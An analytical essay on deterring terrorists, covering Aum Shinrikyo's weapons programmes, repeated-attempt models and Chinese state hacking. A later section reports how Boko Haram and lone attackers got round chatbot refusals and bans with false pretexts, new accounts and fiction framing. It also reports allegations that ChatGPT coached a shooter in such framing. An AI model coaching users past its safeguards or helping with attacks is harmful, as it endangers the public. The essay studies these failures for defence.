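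In the decision rule, publicity from any attempt is part of E, the gain from trying whether or not the attack works. Suppose a group values a successful attack at 100 units and the publicity from any attempt at another 40. If the chance of success is 60 percent, an attempt is worth 100 units on average. If a defence halves the chance of success to 30 percent, the average value falls to 70 units, a drop of only 30 percent.

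Strategic denial aims to make successful attacks and publicity less valuable to terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend refusing to make concessions, and van Ginkel mentions helping the public cope with fear and stopping governments from overreacting. Refusing to pay ransom for hostages denies a group both its objective and the money for its next attack. But refusing concessions is easier when a group wants something the government controls. A group that mainly wants to frighten people or attract recruits may get what it wants from the news coverage.

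These ideas are plausible but largely unproven. START found no studies of whether governments had deterred terrorists by making them doubt that successful attacks would achieve their goals. It found only anecdotes to support the claim that strategic denial matters more than tactical denial.

### How much evidence there is

START scored the support for several claims about deterring violent extremist groups, drawing on this review and on START's *Deterrence will be enhanced if the government shows determination* (2012).

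| Claim | Score | Evidence START found |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt that successful attacks will achieve a group's goals deters violence | 0 | None for or against |
| Strategic denial matters more than tactical denial | 1 | Anecdotes |
| A resilient public strengthens denial | 1 | Anecdotes |
| A determined government strengthens deterrence | 4 | One systematic case study |
| Long-term attrition can wear groups down | 6 | Comparative case studies |

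The highest-scoring claim is only partly about deterrence, because a group can collapse when the state has killed or imprisoned its members, even if the survivors are willing to continue. START also notes that deterrence is hard to prove, because researchers have to explain why an attack didn't happen.

Evidence is scarce well beyond these claims. Insurance Journal quotes LaFree as saying that only seven of about 20,000 studies of terrorism since September 11 had tried to test whether government strategies worked. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review describes an almost complete absence of high-quality evaluations. Sin is more optimistic and thinks the literature has answered those who consider deterrence the wrong framework for terrorism. But much of the progress he describes is in concepts and models, which still need testing.

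Recent studies with more data have not settled the question. *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (2023) covered 28 European countries and reported that more arrests and convictions reduced attacks, while longer sentences might increase them. A later reanalysis estimated that the study had 57 percent fewer observations than it claimed. After accounting for the missing data, the reanalysis found that none of the effects was statistically significant.

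*Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* used monthly figures from Israel for 2009 to 2023 and found that imprisonment reduced attacks, while killing attackers had no significant effect. The study calls imprisonment a deterrent, but attacks could have fallen because the people in prison were unable to carry them out.

Wolfowicz and Salama, in *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025), compared the effects of arrests in different settings and concluded that studies of a single setting may not generalise well. Both the backlash in Northern Ireland and any success in Israel may therefore be poor guides to other conflicts.

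## What stopped groups that sought mass-casualty weapons

Very few terrorists have seriously tried to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The rest may not have wanted them much, or the cost, the skill required or the danger of getting caught may have put them off. Researchers know little about groups that never tried, so it is hard to tell which reason mattered most. One group that did try strongly wanted these weapons and had plenty of money, so its failures must have had other causes.

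### A cult with a billion dollars

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga studio Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara first taught that he could prevent the apocalypse, then that only his followers would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, thinks the last change followed a 1990 parliamentary election in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to the Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025).

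Much of what is known about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team that interviewed former leaders of the cult, some on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons because the biological ones had apparently hurt nobody.

Japanese government estimates put Aum Shinrikyo's assets at over 100 billion yen (about $1 billion at the time), according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Followers handed over their savings and homes. The cult also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 a bottle, and collected $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving town. Its science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members.

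Bleek puts spending on unconventional weapons in the millions of dollars, a small part of this fortune. Some of the assets were land and buildings that would have taken time to sell, but the cult was not short of cash. Japanese newspapers reported that it had paid foreign companies more than $400 million in three years, mostly for computers. Money was not the main obstacle to its weapons research, since it could have afforded several times as much.

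### What the money could not buy

The cult made its first biological attacks in 1990, using trucks to spray liquid near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. It tried again in 1993. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, not even the members who breathed in the spray. One member fell into a fermentation tank and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms afterwards.

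Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous organism. Even with one, it would probably have failed at a later stage. When several stages all have to work, fixing one of them may help little. If there are four stages and a group has a 30 percent chance of completing each, its chance of completing all four is 0.8 percent. Making one stage certain raises that only to 2.7 percent.

Seiichi Endo, who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological work, had trained as a virologist and had little practice with bacteria. Danzig said the job required "a hands-on feel", according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report carried by the Center for a New American Security. Most of the cult's scientists had good degrees but were young and inexperienced (Olson, *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?*, 1999). The cult tried to recruit foreign weapons engineers and failed.

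Practice can matter more than education even for ordinary bombs. The US National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* compares the doctors whose car bombs failed in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the petty criminals whose 2005 bombing of London's transport system killed 56 people, including themselves.

Bad management also contributed a lot to the cult's failures. Leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara, so he probably overestimated the chance of success. Members quickly lost interest in projects and paid little attention to technical problems. They also searched for uranium in Australia and researched earthquake machines. Even their plan to manufacture 1,000 assault rifles largely failed. Bleek blames bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more patient group with the same money might get further.

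Aum worked on chemical weapons at the same time and came to rely on them as its biological attacks failed. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and had reportedly joined because the cult's laboratories were better than his university's. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in Matsumoto to kill the judges in a lawsuit against it. The wind changed and the judges survived, but seven residents died, and an eighth died years later.

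This was displacement caused by a lack of skill. The cult still wanted to kill many people, and switched to a weapon its members were better able to make. They never learned to spread it with any precision, which is one reason the two sarin attacks killed 22 people rather than thousands.

### How fear of the police delayed and then hastened the attacks

In autumn 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, not knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The arrests led the cult to expect a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

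CNAS reports that police pursuit of the cult was "remarkably lax", yet occasional police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times. Fearing that investigators might trace an order, the cult also avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material and used less reliable sources, which lowered the quality of its work. The threat of punishment therefore reduced the cult's chance of success but never persuaded its leaders to give up.

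Police missed several chances to discover the cult's weapons work. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from one of the cult's buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto attack, local police treated an innocent resident as their main suspect.

By March 1995 the police were finally preparing to search the cult's premises. The Senate investigators found documents indicating that members of Japan's armed forces had warned the cult, which then launched the subway attack. The investigators say the raid was planned for 20 March, the day of the attack, while The Asahi Shimbun gives 22 March as the earliest date.

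The same fear of a raid had different effects in 1990 and 1995 because the cult's alternatives had changed. The alternative to attacking immediately was to wait and prepare a bigger attack. If an immediate attack is worth 40 units to the leaders and a later, bigger one is worth 60, they wait. If they then learn that the police have an 80 percent chance of stopping them first, waiting is worth only 12 units and they attack. The threat of prison no longer deters them much either, because they already face it for earlier murders.

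Japanese officials disagree about whether anyone could have prevented the subway attack. Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation, has said he feels responsible for the "indecision" that let the cult strike first. In *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, another officer says nobody could have foreseen it. Kakimi also said that six followers of the cult were serving in the Tokyo police, and they may have warned it about the planned search. A visible police presence might have slowed the cult in its early years, but by 1995 the police needed to search without warning.

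### Al-Qaeda and Anders Breivik

Al-Qaeda wanted unconventional weapons too, but did not depend on them. In a 1999 memo Ayman al-Zawahiri, later its leader, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. After his followers had failed repeatedly, Asahara decided instead that the Americans had exaggerated the threat to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

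Al-Qaeda looked for outside experts and had a small biological programme in Afghanistan, which the American-led invasion ended in late 2001. By then the group had killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners. It put most of its effort into tactics it already knew how to use, whereas Aum kept returning to unconventional weapons after each failure. Preference alone can't explain al-Qaeda's lack of unconventional attacks, because the group also lost its laboratory and some of its staff.

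Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right terrorist who acted alone, killed 77 people on 22 July 2011 when he bombed the government district in Oslo and then shot people at a political youth camp on the island of Utøya. *Terrorist Target Selection* found that he had considered more than 65 targets and made concrete plans for about a third of them, but attacked only two. The constraints it examines include his skills, money and lack of help, as well as gun laws and unexpected events.

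Breivik had wanted to set off several car bombs, but making them was much harder than he had expected, so he settled for one bomb and a shooting, which required less skill. He was still determined to kill a large number of people. Hemmingby and Bjørgo's *The Dynamics of a Terrorist Targeting Process* describes even this ruthless attacker as constrained throughout. Breivik's manifesto also recommended biological weapons, but Bleek knows of no evidence that he obtained any.

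### How often anyone tries

In mid-2001, Rosenau could name only one group, Aum Shinrikyo, that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents (*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, 2001). That autumn someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. About a decade later, Bleek counted Aum's efforts and the letters as the only known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon.

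The FBI concluded that the sender was a US Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years. He died before trial, and critics have questioned the evidence. If the FBI was right, one experienced person did more harm with a biological weapon than a cult with a billion dollars, which supports the view that skill was the main limit.

Experts had expected far more attacks. In 1979 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that an organisation other than a government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how, after the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no terrorist attack with such a weapon had killed and injured nearly as many people as the one in Tokyo.

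The 25 years without such an attack are stronger evidence against some of these predictions than others. If terrorists had an even chance of carrying one out in any five-year period, the probability of 25 years without one would be about 3 percent. With an even chance in any ten-year period, it would be 18 percent, so that forecast could have been reasonable. Both figures assume that the risk stayed constant, but Danzig thought that advances in biology and smaller chemical equipment were increasing it, and AI may increase it further by supplying some of the missing skill.

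JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, examined whether analysts could predict catastrophic terrorism. It said such attacks have little or no historical record on which to build a statistical model. A count of two biological attempts is good reason to think attempts are rare, but it gives only a rough idea of the chance of another.

The usual explanation for this rarity is that most violent groups get more from simple, reliable methods. A group might value a successful bombing at 50 units and a successful biological attack at 1,000. If the bombing has an 80 percent chance of working and the biological attack 1 percent, they are worth 40 and 10 units on average, so the group would choose the bomb. Breivik killed more than three times as many people with a bomb and guns as Aum did in its two sarin attacks.

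The calculation changes for someone who wants to kill indiscriminately on a huge scale and cares little for anything smaller. If a bombing is worth only 5 units to such a person, its average value is 4, and the biological attack becomes the better choice. Asahara seems to have been close to this way of thinking, since he believed his followers should help to end the world. Bleek found that moral inhibitions played little part in the cult's move from killing individuals to trying to kill crowds, though he warns against generalising from such a strange group.

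Both arguments can be right, because they concern different people. The preference for reliable weapons explains why most terrorists don't try to make biological ones, but it does little to predict whether another leader like Asahara will.

### When one success is enough

A fraudster's occasional successes have to pay for all the failures, and a long run of failures can use up the fraudster's savings. Aum had enough money to fail for years, and its leaders valued one large attack so highly that no likely run of failures would have made them stop.

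Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which many chambers "prove to be harmless, but some chambers are loaded" (quoted in CNAS, 2011). Attackers also take a risk each time, because any attempt may lead the police to them. According to Fox News' *Study*, the researchers concluded that terrorists need time for trial and error, which exposes them to disruption. Their rule of thumb was that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The police therefore have more time to detect work on more ambitious weapons.

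Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and r the chance that the police permanently stop the group after a failed one. If these stay the same and the group never runs out of money, its chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + r − p·r)

The table gives the result for invented figures, with a 2 percent chance of success at each attempt.

| Chance of being stopped after each failure | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 50 attempts | Success with no limit on attempts |
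|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 64% | 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 52% | 67% |
| 10% | 12% | 17% | 17% |

If the police never notice failed attempts, a group that can keep trying indefinitely will eventually succeed. A less skilled group, with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt instead of 2 percent, only takes longer. But if each failure carries a 10 percent chance of the group being stopped, that difference in skill cuts the chance of eventual success from 17 percent to 9 percent. A lack of skill therefore gives much better protection when someone is looking for failed attempts.

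Real attempts are not independent, however. If Aum never had a dangerous organism, its biological attacks were all bound to fail for the same reason, and fifty more would have failed too. Its chances improved when it switched to chemical weapons. Other groups might learn from each failure, in which case p would rise over time and the table would understate the danger.

Aum's failed attacks also put the group at very little risk. The authorities did not notice the attacks in 1990 and left the 1993 samples untested. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may be a warning of a more successful one, and that a firmer response to a group's early crimes could make later ones less likely. Aum's early crimes included the murder of a lawyer who represented its followers' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son, more than five years before the subway attack.

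## How terrorists and lone attackers have dealt with AI safeguards

Aum Shinrikyo never recruited the weapons engineers it wanted, but a violent group today can ask a chatbot technical questions. The answers it gets depend partly on the model's safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans, and partly on how hard the group tries to get around them.

Most early evidence about terrorists' use of AI came from what they posted online, which was largely propaganda. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) described terrorists as relatively slow to adopt AI. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study suggesting that at least one group had moved much faster. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria.

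### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram has two rival factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State. Both had set up AI units, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The units asked chatbots about explosives, captured weapons, battlefield tactics and what had gone wrong in past attacks. They turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other users. Each unit had five to 20 members, according to Security Management's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions to a commander or a member of the unit.

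Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, came to Boko Haram camps to teach selected commanders how to write prompts and get around chatbots' refusals. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. A former commander said he first saw OpenAI's logo at one of these lessons, as Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*.

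Chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but former members described the refusals as manageable. A trained user could give an innocent reason for asking, try another company's chatbot or ask a foreign trainer for help. If a company blocked an account, the unit moved to another.

The group chose to do all this despite the expense, risk and delay. The laptops and subscriptions took money, although Islamic State supplied at least some of both. The units used people who could have done other work. Bringing dozens of leaders together gave the Nigerian army a chance to kill or capture them all at once, and restricting access meant that a fighter with an urgent question had to wait. By comparison, the group only had to try again after a refusal or change accounts after a ban.

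Training and equipment are mostly fixed costs, which a group can spread over many questions. Suppose a group spends $30,000 a year on them and asks 3,000 questions, which comes to $10 a question. A person working alone who needed the same $30,000 of preparation to ask 30 questions would pay $1,000 for each. If better safeguards doubled the group's costs, it would pay $20 a question.

The group accepted much heavier losses than these. *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, published by The Decoder, reports that fighters asked AI how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around army bases after seeing motorcycles jump over bridges in a film. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump. Safeguards mattered little in this case because the question is harmless when most people ask it. But a group willing to lose 18 fighters in training is unlikely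 to give up after a few refusals.

Boko Haram's next best option was usually to carry out the same attack without AI. If chatbots had kept refusing to help, the group would have lost whatever AI added to its attacks but would presumably have kept fighting. Safeguards can therefore deter a group from relying on a chatbot without deterring it from violence.

### Memories of older chatbots

Juelich's evidence comes from interviewees' memories of models that companies have since replaced. They mostly described use in 2023 and 2024, with one account running into 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, but those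 are probably the years the interviewees were recalling. Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would work against current safeguards.

She also did not measure uplift, which is how much further a person gets with an AI model than with other available sources. Former members said their bombs had become more powerful. One said the group had once lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent into an attack, and had learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. These gains may be real, but the same jihadist networks had long passed on weapons skills and tactics in person, so former members may have credited AI with some of what people had taught them.

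Google disputes that its model, Gemini, gave dangerous help. Its spokesman Karl Ryan said the company's experts had reviewed the research and "found the responses were neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse", according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, and former fighters may have exaggerated. Outsiders would need to see the original conversations to judge who is right. Even if Google is right about Gemini, the units consulted several companies' chatbots and could have combined answers that were too vague to use separately.

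Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how hard an organised group will work to get round a refusal, but much less about the filters that companies reserve for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic opened its filters to public testing only in February 2025, after most of the events the former members described.

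### Attackers with nobody to train them

Lone actors plan and carry out attacks without an organisation's direction. Some used to get advice over social media from "virtual planners", who were members of terrorist groups in conflict zones. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that lone actors have to some extent turned to chatbots for such advice.

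Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes two cases from 2025. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police. In May, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates after spending months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that, according to Indian investigators, a suspect in a Delhi bombing who was linked to an al-Qaeda affiliate had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a rocket. Public accounts of such cases give much more detail on what the attackers asked than on how often the chatbot refused or whether its answers made any difference.

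Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI helped with the practical side of terrorism or mass violence. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports more than 30 such cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Those people might have died even without AI's help. The tracker is also bound to miss anyone who gave up after a refusal, so it can't show how often safeguards work.

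### A ban and a second account

The best-documented case is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. An 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. They banned it for breaking the company's rules but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for telling the police. The law firm Edelson's article *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police.

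The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI runs a system to catch banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The ban therefore seems to have caused her no more trouble than having to use another account, the same small inconvenience that Boko Haram's units faced, and she had no trainers to help her.

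ChatGPT may have coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In September 2026, *Mother Jones* described alleged conversations in which ChatGPT advised her to present violent questions as fiction so that it would answer them, and told her what a shotgun could do in a classroom. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes some of the advice as "Just be clever about it." The *Winnipeg Free Press* article *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the *Mother Jones* article did not describe its sources. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT gave a teenager the kind of coaching that Boko Haram had relied on foreign operatives to provide.

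Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, and a California judge has ordered the company to make public the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the release date as 8 December. Tactical advice and guidance on making weapons will stay sealed, so the public may learn how ChatGPT responded to her but be unable to judge how useful its answers were.

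Reporting the attacker to the police could have hindered her much more than the ban did. The threat of punishment may not have mattered to her, but officers might have questioned her, warned her family or removed any weapons, which could have left her unable to attack. Nobody can know whether they would have. OpenAI's reviewers saw no imminent plan in June 2025, and the police might have reached the same conclusion.

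O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under its current rules, which recognize that a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The change resembles lowering the cut-off in Herley's model of scammers, since it should catch more real plans but also more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

### One question at a time

In a benchmark published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how often models refuse, which former fighters' memories and court records can't show. It graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 leading models to requests based on real terrorist cases. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

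| Responses in the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused completely | 57% |
| Began with a refusal, then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Complied when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Complied when the user claimed to be doing research | 42% |
| Refused requests about explosives | about 80% |
| Refused requests about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms | about a third |

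The two compliance rates come from the same requests with only the stated purpose changed. Lying about the purpose takes a few seconds and needs no technical skill, so a safeguard that depends on the user's explanation adds almost nothing to C and mainly stops people who admit what they want. Safeguards don't always stop openly violent users either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots with prompts that hinted at a planned attack, and eight helped in more than half of their responses. That is much higher than 17 percent, perhaps because the testers only hinted at violence and asked for things like school maps, which most people want for harmless reasons.

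Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark tested models by asking each question once, in English, with no jailbreak or follow-up, so it did not measure attackers' persistence. If each attempt at a question about explosives had an independent 20 percent chance of getting an answer, five attempts would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one version of a question may catch the others too. Some answers would also be wrong or useless, and the benchmark graded text without showing that anyone could use it to carry out an attack.

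A user who keeps trying also gives the company more chances to notice them. The formula for Aum's repeated attacks, p / (p + r − p·r), applies here if p is the chance that an attempt gets an answer and r is the chance that the company permanently stops the user after a refusal. If p is 20 percent, the user eventually gets an answer 71 percent of the time when r is 10 percent, and 33 percent of the time when r is 50 percent. If a banned user can open another account, r is close to zero and the user will almost certainly get an answer eventually.

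### Efficiency or transformation

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that chatbots help terrorists do familiar things faster but seldom give them new abilities. Attackers could already study a target from a laptop, and chatbots make mistakes. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions, and unconventional weapons still require a lot of skill. Spending on hypothetical AI catastrophes also leaves governments less money for other counterterrorism work.

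CSIS similarly expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. Many attacks fail because the people involved panic, lack experience or organise them badly, and better advice won't prevent all of these failures. Dass expects more attacks to involve AI, but he doubts that AI will make them more successful.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person can eventually find most of the information elsewhere. But he argues, in comments quoted by DW, that chatbots help people who lacked the time, money or ability to do so. He compares them to a bomb-making coach rather than a manual. A coach can answer follow-up questions, correct mistakes and encourage someone who might otherwise have lost interest.

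Much of what Juelich found fits the sceptics' description, since Boko Haram mostly used AI to get better at things it already did. She told the Washington Examiner that AI worked as an "operational assistant". Her findings are stronger evidence against the idea that terrorists are slow to adopt AI. Chatbots are cheap and easy to use, which is what Glazzard and colleagues say terrorists look for in a technology.

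The two sides disagree more about how much efficiency matters. Broekaert and Clarke, who studied innovation by Islamic State, expect AI to make likely scenarios only moderately worse, but warn that small gains can compound. In the earlier example of a weapon that takes four stages, raising the chance of completing each stage from 30 to 45 percent would raise the overall chance of success from 0.8 to 4.1 percent. If AI helped with only two stages because the others depended on laboratory practice, the overall chance would be 1.8 percent.

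A group whose bombings already work 80 percent of the time has much less to gain, because even perfect advice could only raise its success rate to 100 percent. AI could therefore make little difference to experienced bombers but a large difference to a group like Aum, if the group lacked advice rather than practice.

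## State-sponsored attackers and political costs

A government can hire the kind of specialists that Aum Shinrikyo failed to recruit, and it pays them whether or not an attack works. The government, not the hacker, decides whether the work is worth continuing.

Governments that sponsor attacks seldom gain money from them. The plans for a fighter aircraft or a foreign minister's emails have strategic value, which is hard to compare with the cost of stealing them. The people involved rarely stand trial. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, think an indicted Chinese hacker is unlikely to be tried without travelling to a country that would hand them over. The remaining deterrents are political costs, such as sanctions and damaged relations.

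### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, examines how someone might steal the files that make up a trained AI model and sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of AI companies' research ideas.

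| Level | Typical attackers | People | Time | Maximum budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and skilled hackers who attack at random | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorist groups, disloyal employees | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
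| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

At OC4, the budget is $100,000 per person for a year's work, which would cover little beyond wages. Much of a state's advantage comes from outside the budget, from its existing infrastructure, the communications it can intercept and the legal protection it gives its staff.

A state can also spread the cost of its tools over many attacks. RAND uses an illustrative price of $500,000 for a Chrome browser exploit. A gang that needs it for a single victim has to earn back the whole sum from that attack, but a state that uses it on 50 targets spends only $10,000 per target.

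### What states have to ration

Even rich states can't attack everything. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the staff and budget limits in the table, 100 of these operations would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. The US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, enough for only three operations at the maximum OC5 budget.

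Experts who spend a year on one target are not available for another. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) lists dissidents, activists in Tibet and Xinjiang, and the South China Sea dispute among what else China's spies have to follow, and says that nobody knows where commercial secrets rank. State-sponsored attackers may therefore pass over a well-defended company for an easier or more important target.

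Basic precautions also matter against state-sponsored attackers. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that attackers at every level could use exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A state that finds such a weakness can save its best people and exploits for something else. Defending against the top two levels of attacker is far more disruptive than taking these precautions, and may require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

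States also have reason to hold back their most valuable exploits, because a victim who notices one may get the flaw fixed. Suppose an exploit would yield intelligence worth $20 million over the rest of its life, and each use has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. Each use then loses the state an average of $1 million in future intelligence, so it should save the exploit for targets worth more than that. The NSA faced this trade-off during the five years it reportedly used EternalBlue.

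Less secret tools can stay in use for years. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, describes a China-based group that relied on the same set of tools from 2009 to 2014. After a report exposed one of its favourites, the group replaced many of them but kept using some that were already public. Like the criminals Allodi and colleagues studied, it seems to have avoided unnecessary work.

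### The threat of sanctions in 2015

The best-known US attempt to impose political costs on state-sponsored attackers was its response to Chinese theft of trade secrets. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of break-ins at companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with hacking for commercial gain. President Obama authorised sanctions for such theft in April 2015.

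At the end of that August, a few weeks before President Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington, Fortune (2015) relayed a report that Obama's officials were considering "unprecedented economic sanctions" against Chinese companies and individuals. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, who headed China's domestic security commission, to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage.

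The agreement left both countries free to spy for national security. It was also vague about technology with both civilian and military uses, which a thief could claim to have stolen for either purpose.

### A fall that began before the agreement

FireEye identified 262 break-ins by 72 suspected China-based groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. According to MIT Technology Review, the monthly number peaked at just over 70 in September 2013 and had fallen to 10 by the beginning of September 2015. Segal and Laskai put it at fewer than 10 in May 2016. Almost all of the fall therefore came before the American and Chinese presidents reached any agreement.

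The monthly figures must count long-running break-ins several times, because they add up to far more than 262. Some of the fall could therefore have come from hackers spending less time inside each network, perhaps because victims were getting better at removing them. The data also come from FireEye's customers and investigations. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a shift to stealthier attacks could look like a fall in their number.

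There was probably a real decline in Chinese hacking as well. The heads of the NSA and the CIA both reported less of it in 2016. FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had little reason to invent a drop, but that August its executives blamed lower Chinese activity for the company's announced plan to lay off about 10 percent of its staff.

### Washington's threats or Beijing's reforms

FireEye's Kevin Mandia counted the threat of sanctions among the causes of the decline, NDTV reported. That threat came too late to explain most of it. The indictments came early enough to explain it, since the decline began in mid-2014, soon after the Justice Department charged the five officers.

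Xi was reorganising the Chinese armed forces at the same time. He took personal charge of a new body for internet security in February 2014, and at the end of 2015 gave cyber operations the same standing as other branches of the military. He was also cracking down on corruption, and in January 2015 investigators were looking into 16 senior officers.

The corruption campaign may have mattered because some of the hacking was apparently private business. According to the American indictment, a state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Officers who sold their services this way were using government equipment for profit, and Beijing could punish them much more easily than an American court could. James Lewis, a security analyst at CSIS, told MIT Technology Review that less commercial hacking was no great loss to China as a whole but "a huge loss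 for individual companies and PLA units" (the PLA is China's army).

If Lewis is right, Xi gave up little by signing the agreement, since he already wanted to stop this kind of hacking. American pressure could still have influenced the timing. Chinese leaders may have known about their officers' sideline for years and decided to end it only when it began to cause diplomatic trouble.

### The return of commercial hacking

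In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that Chinese hacking and theft had revived over the previous year and that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, Bloomberg reported. But he also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post. In April 2018, CNAS (2018) had found little evidence of obvious violations, partly because the agreement's wording left so much room for argument.

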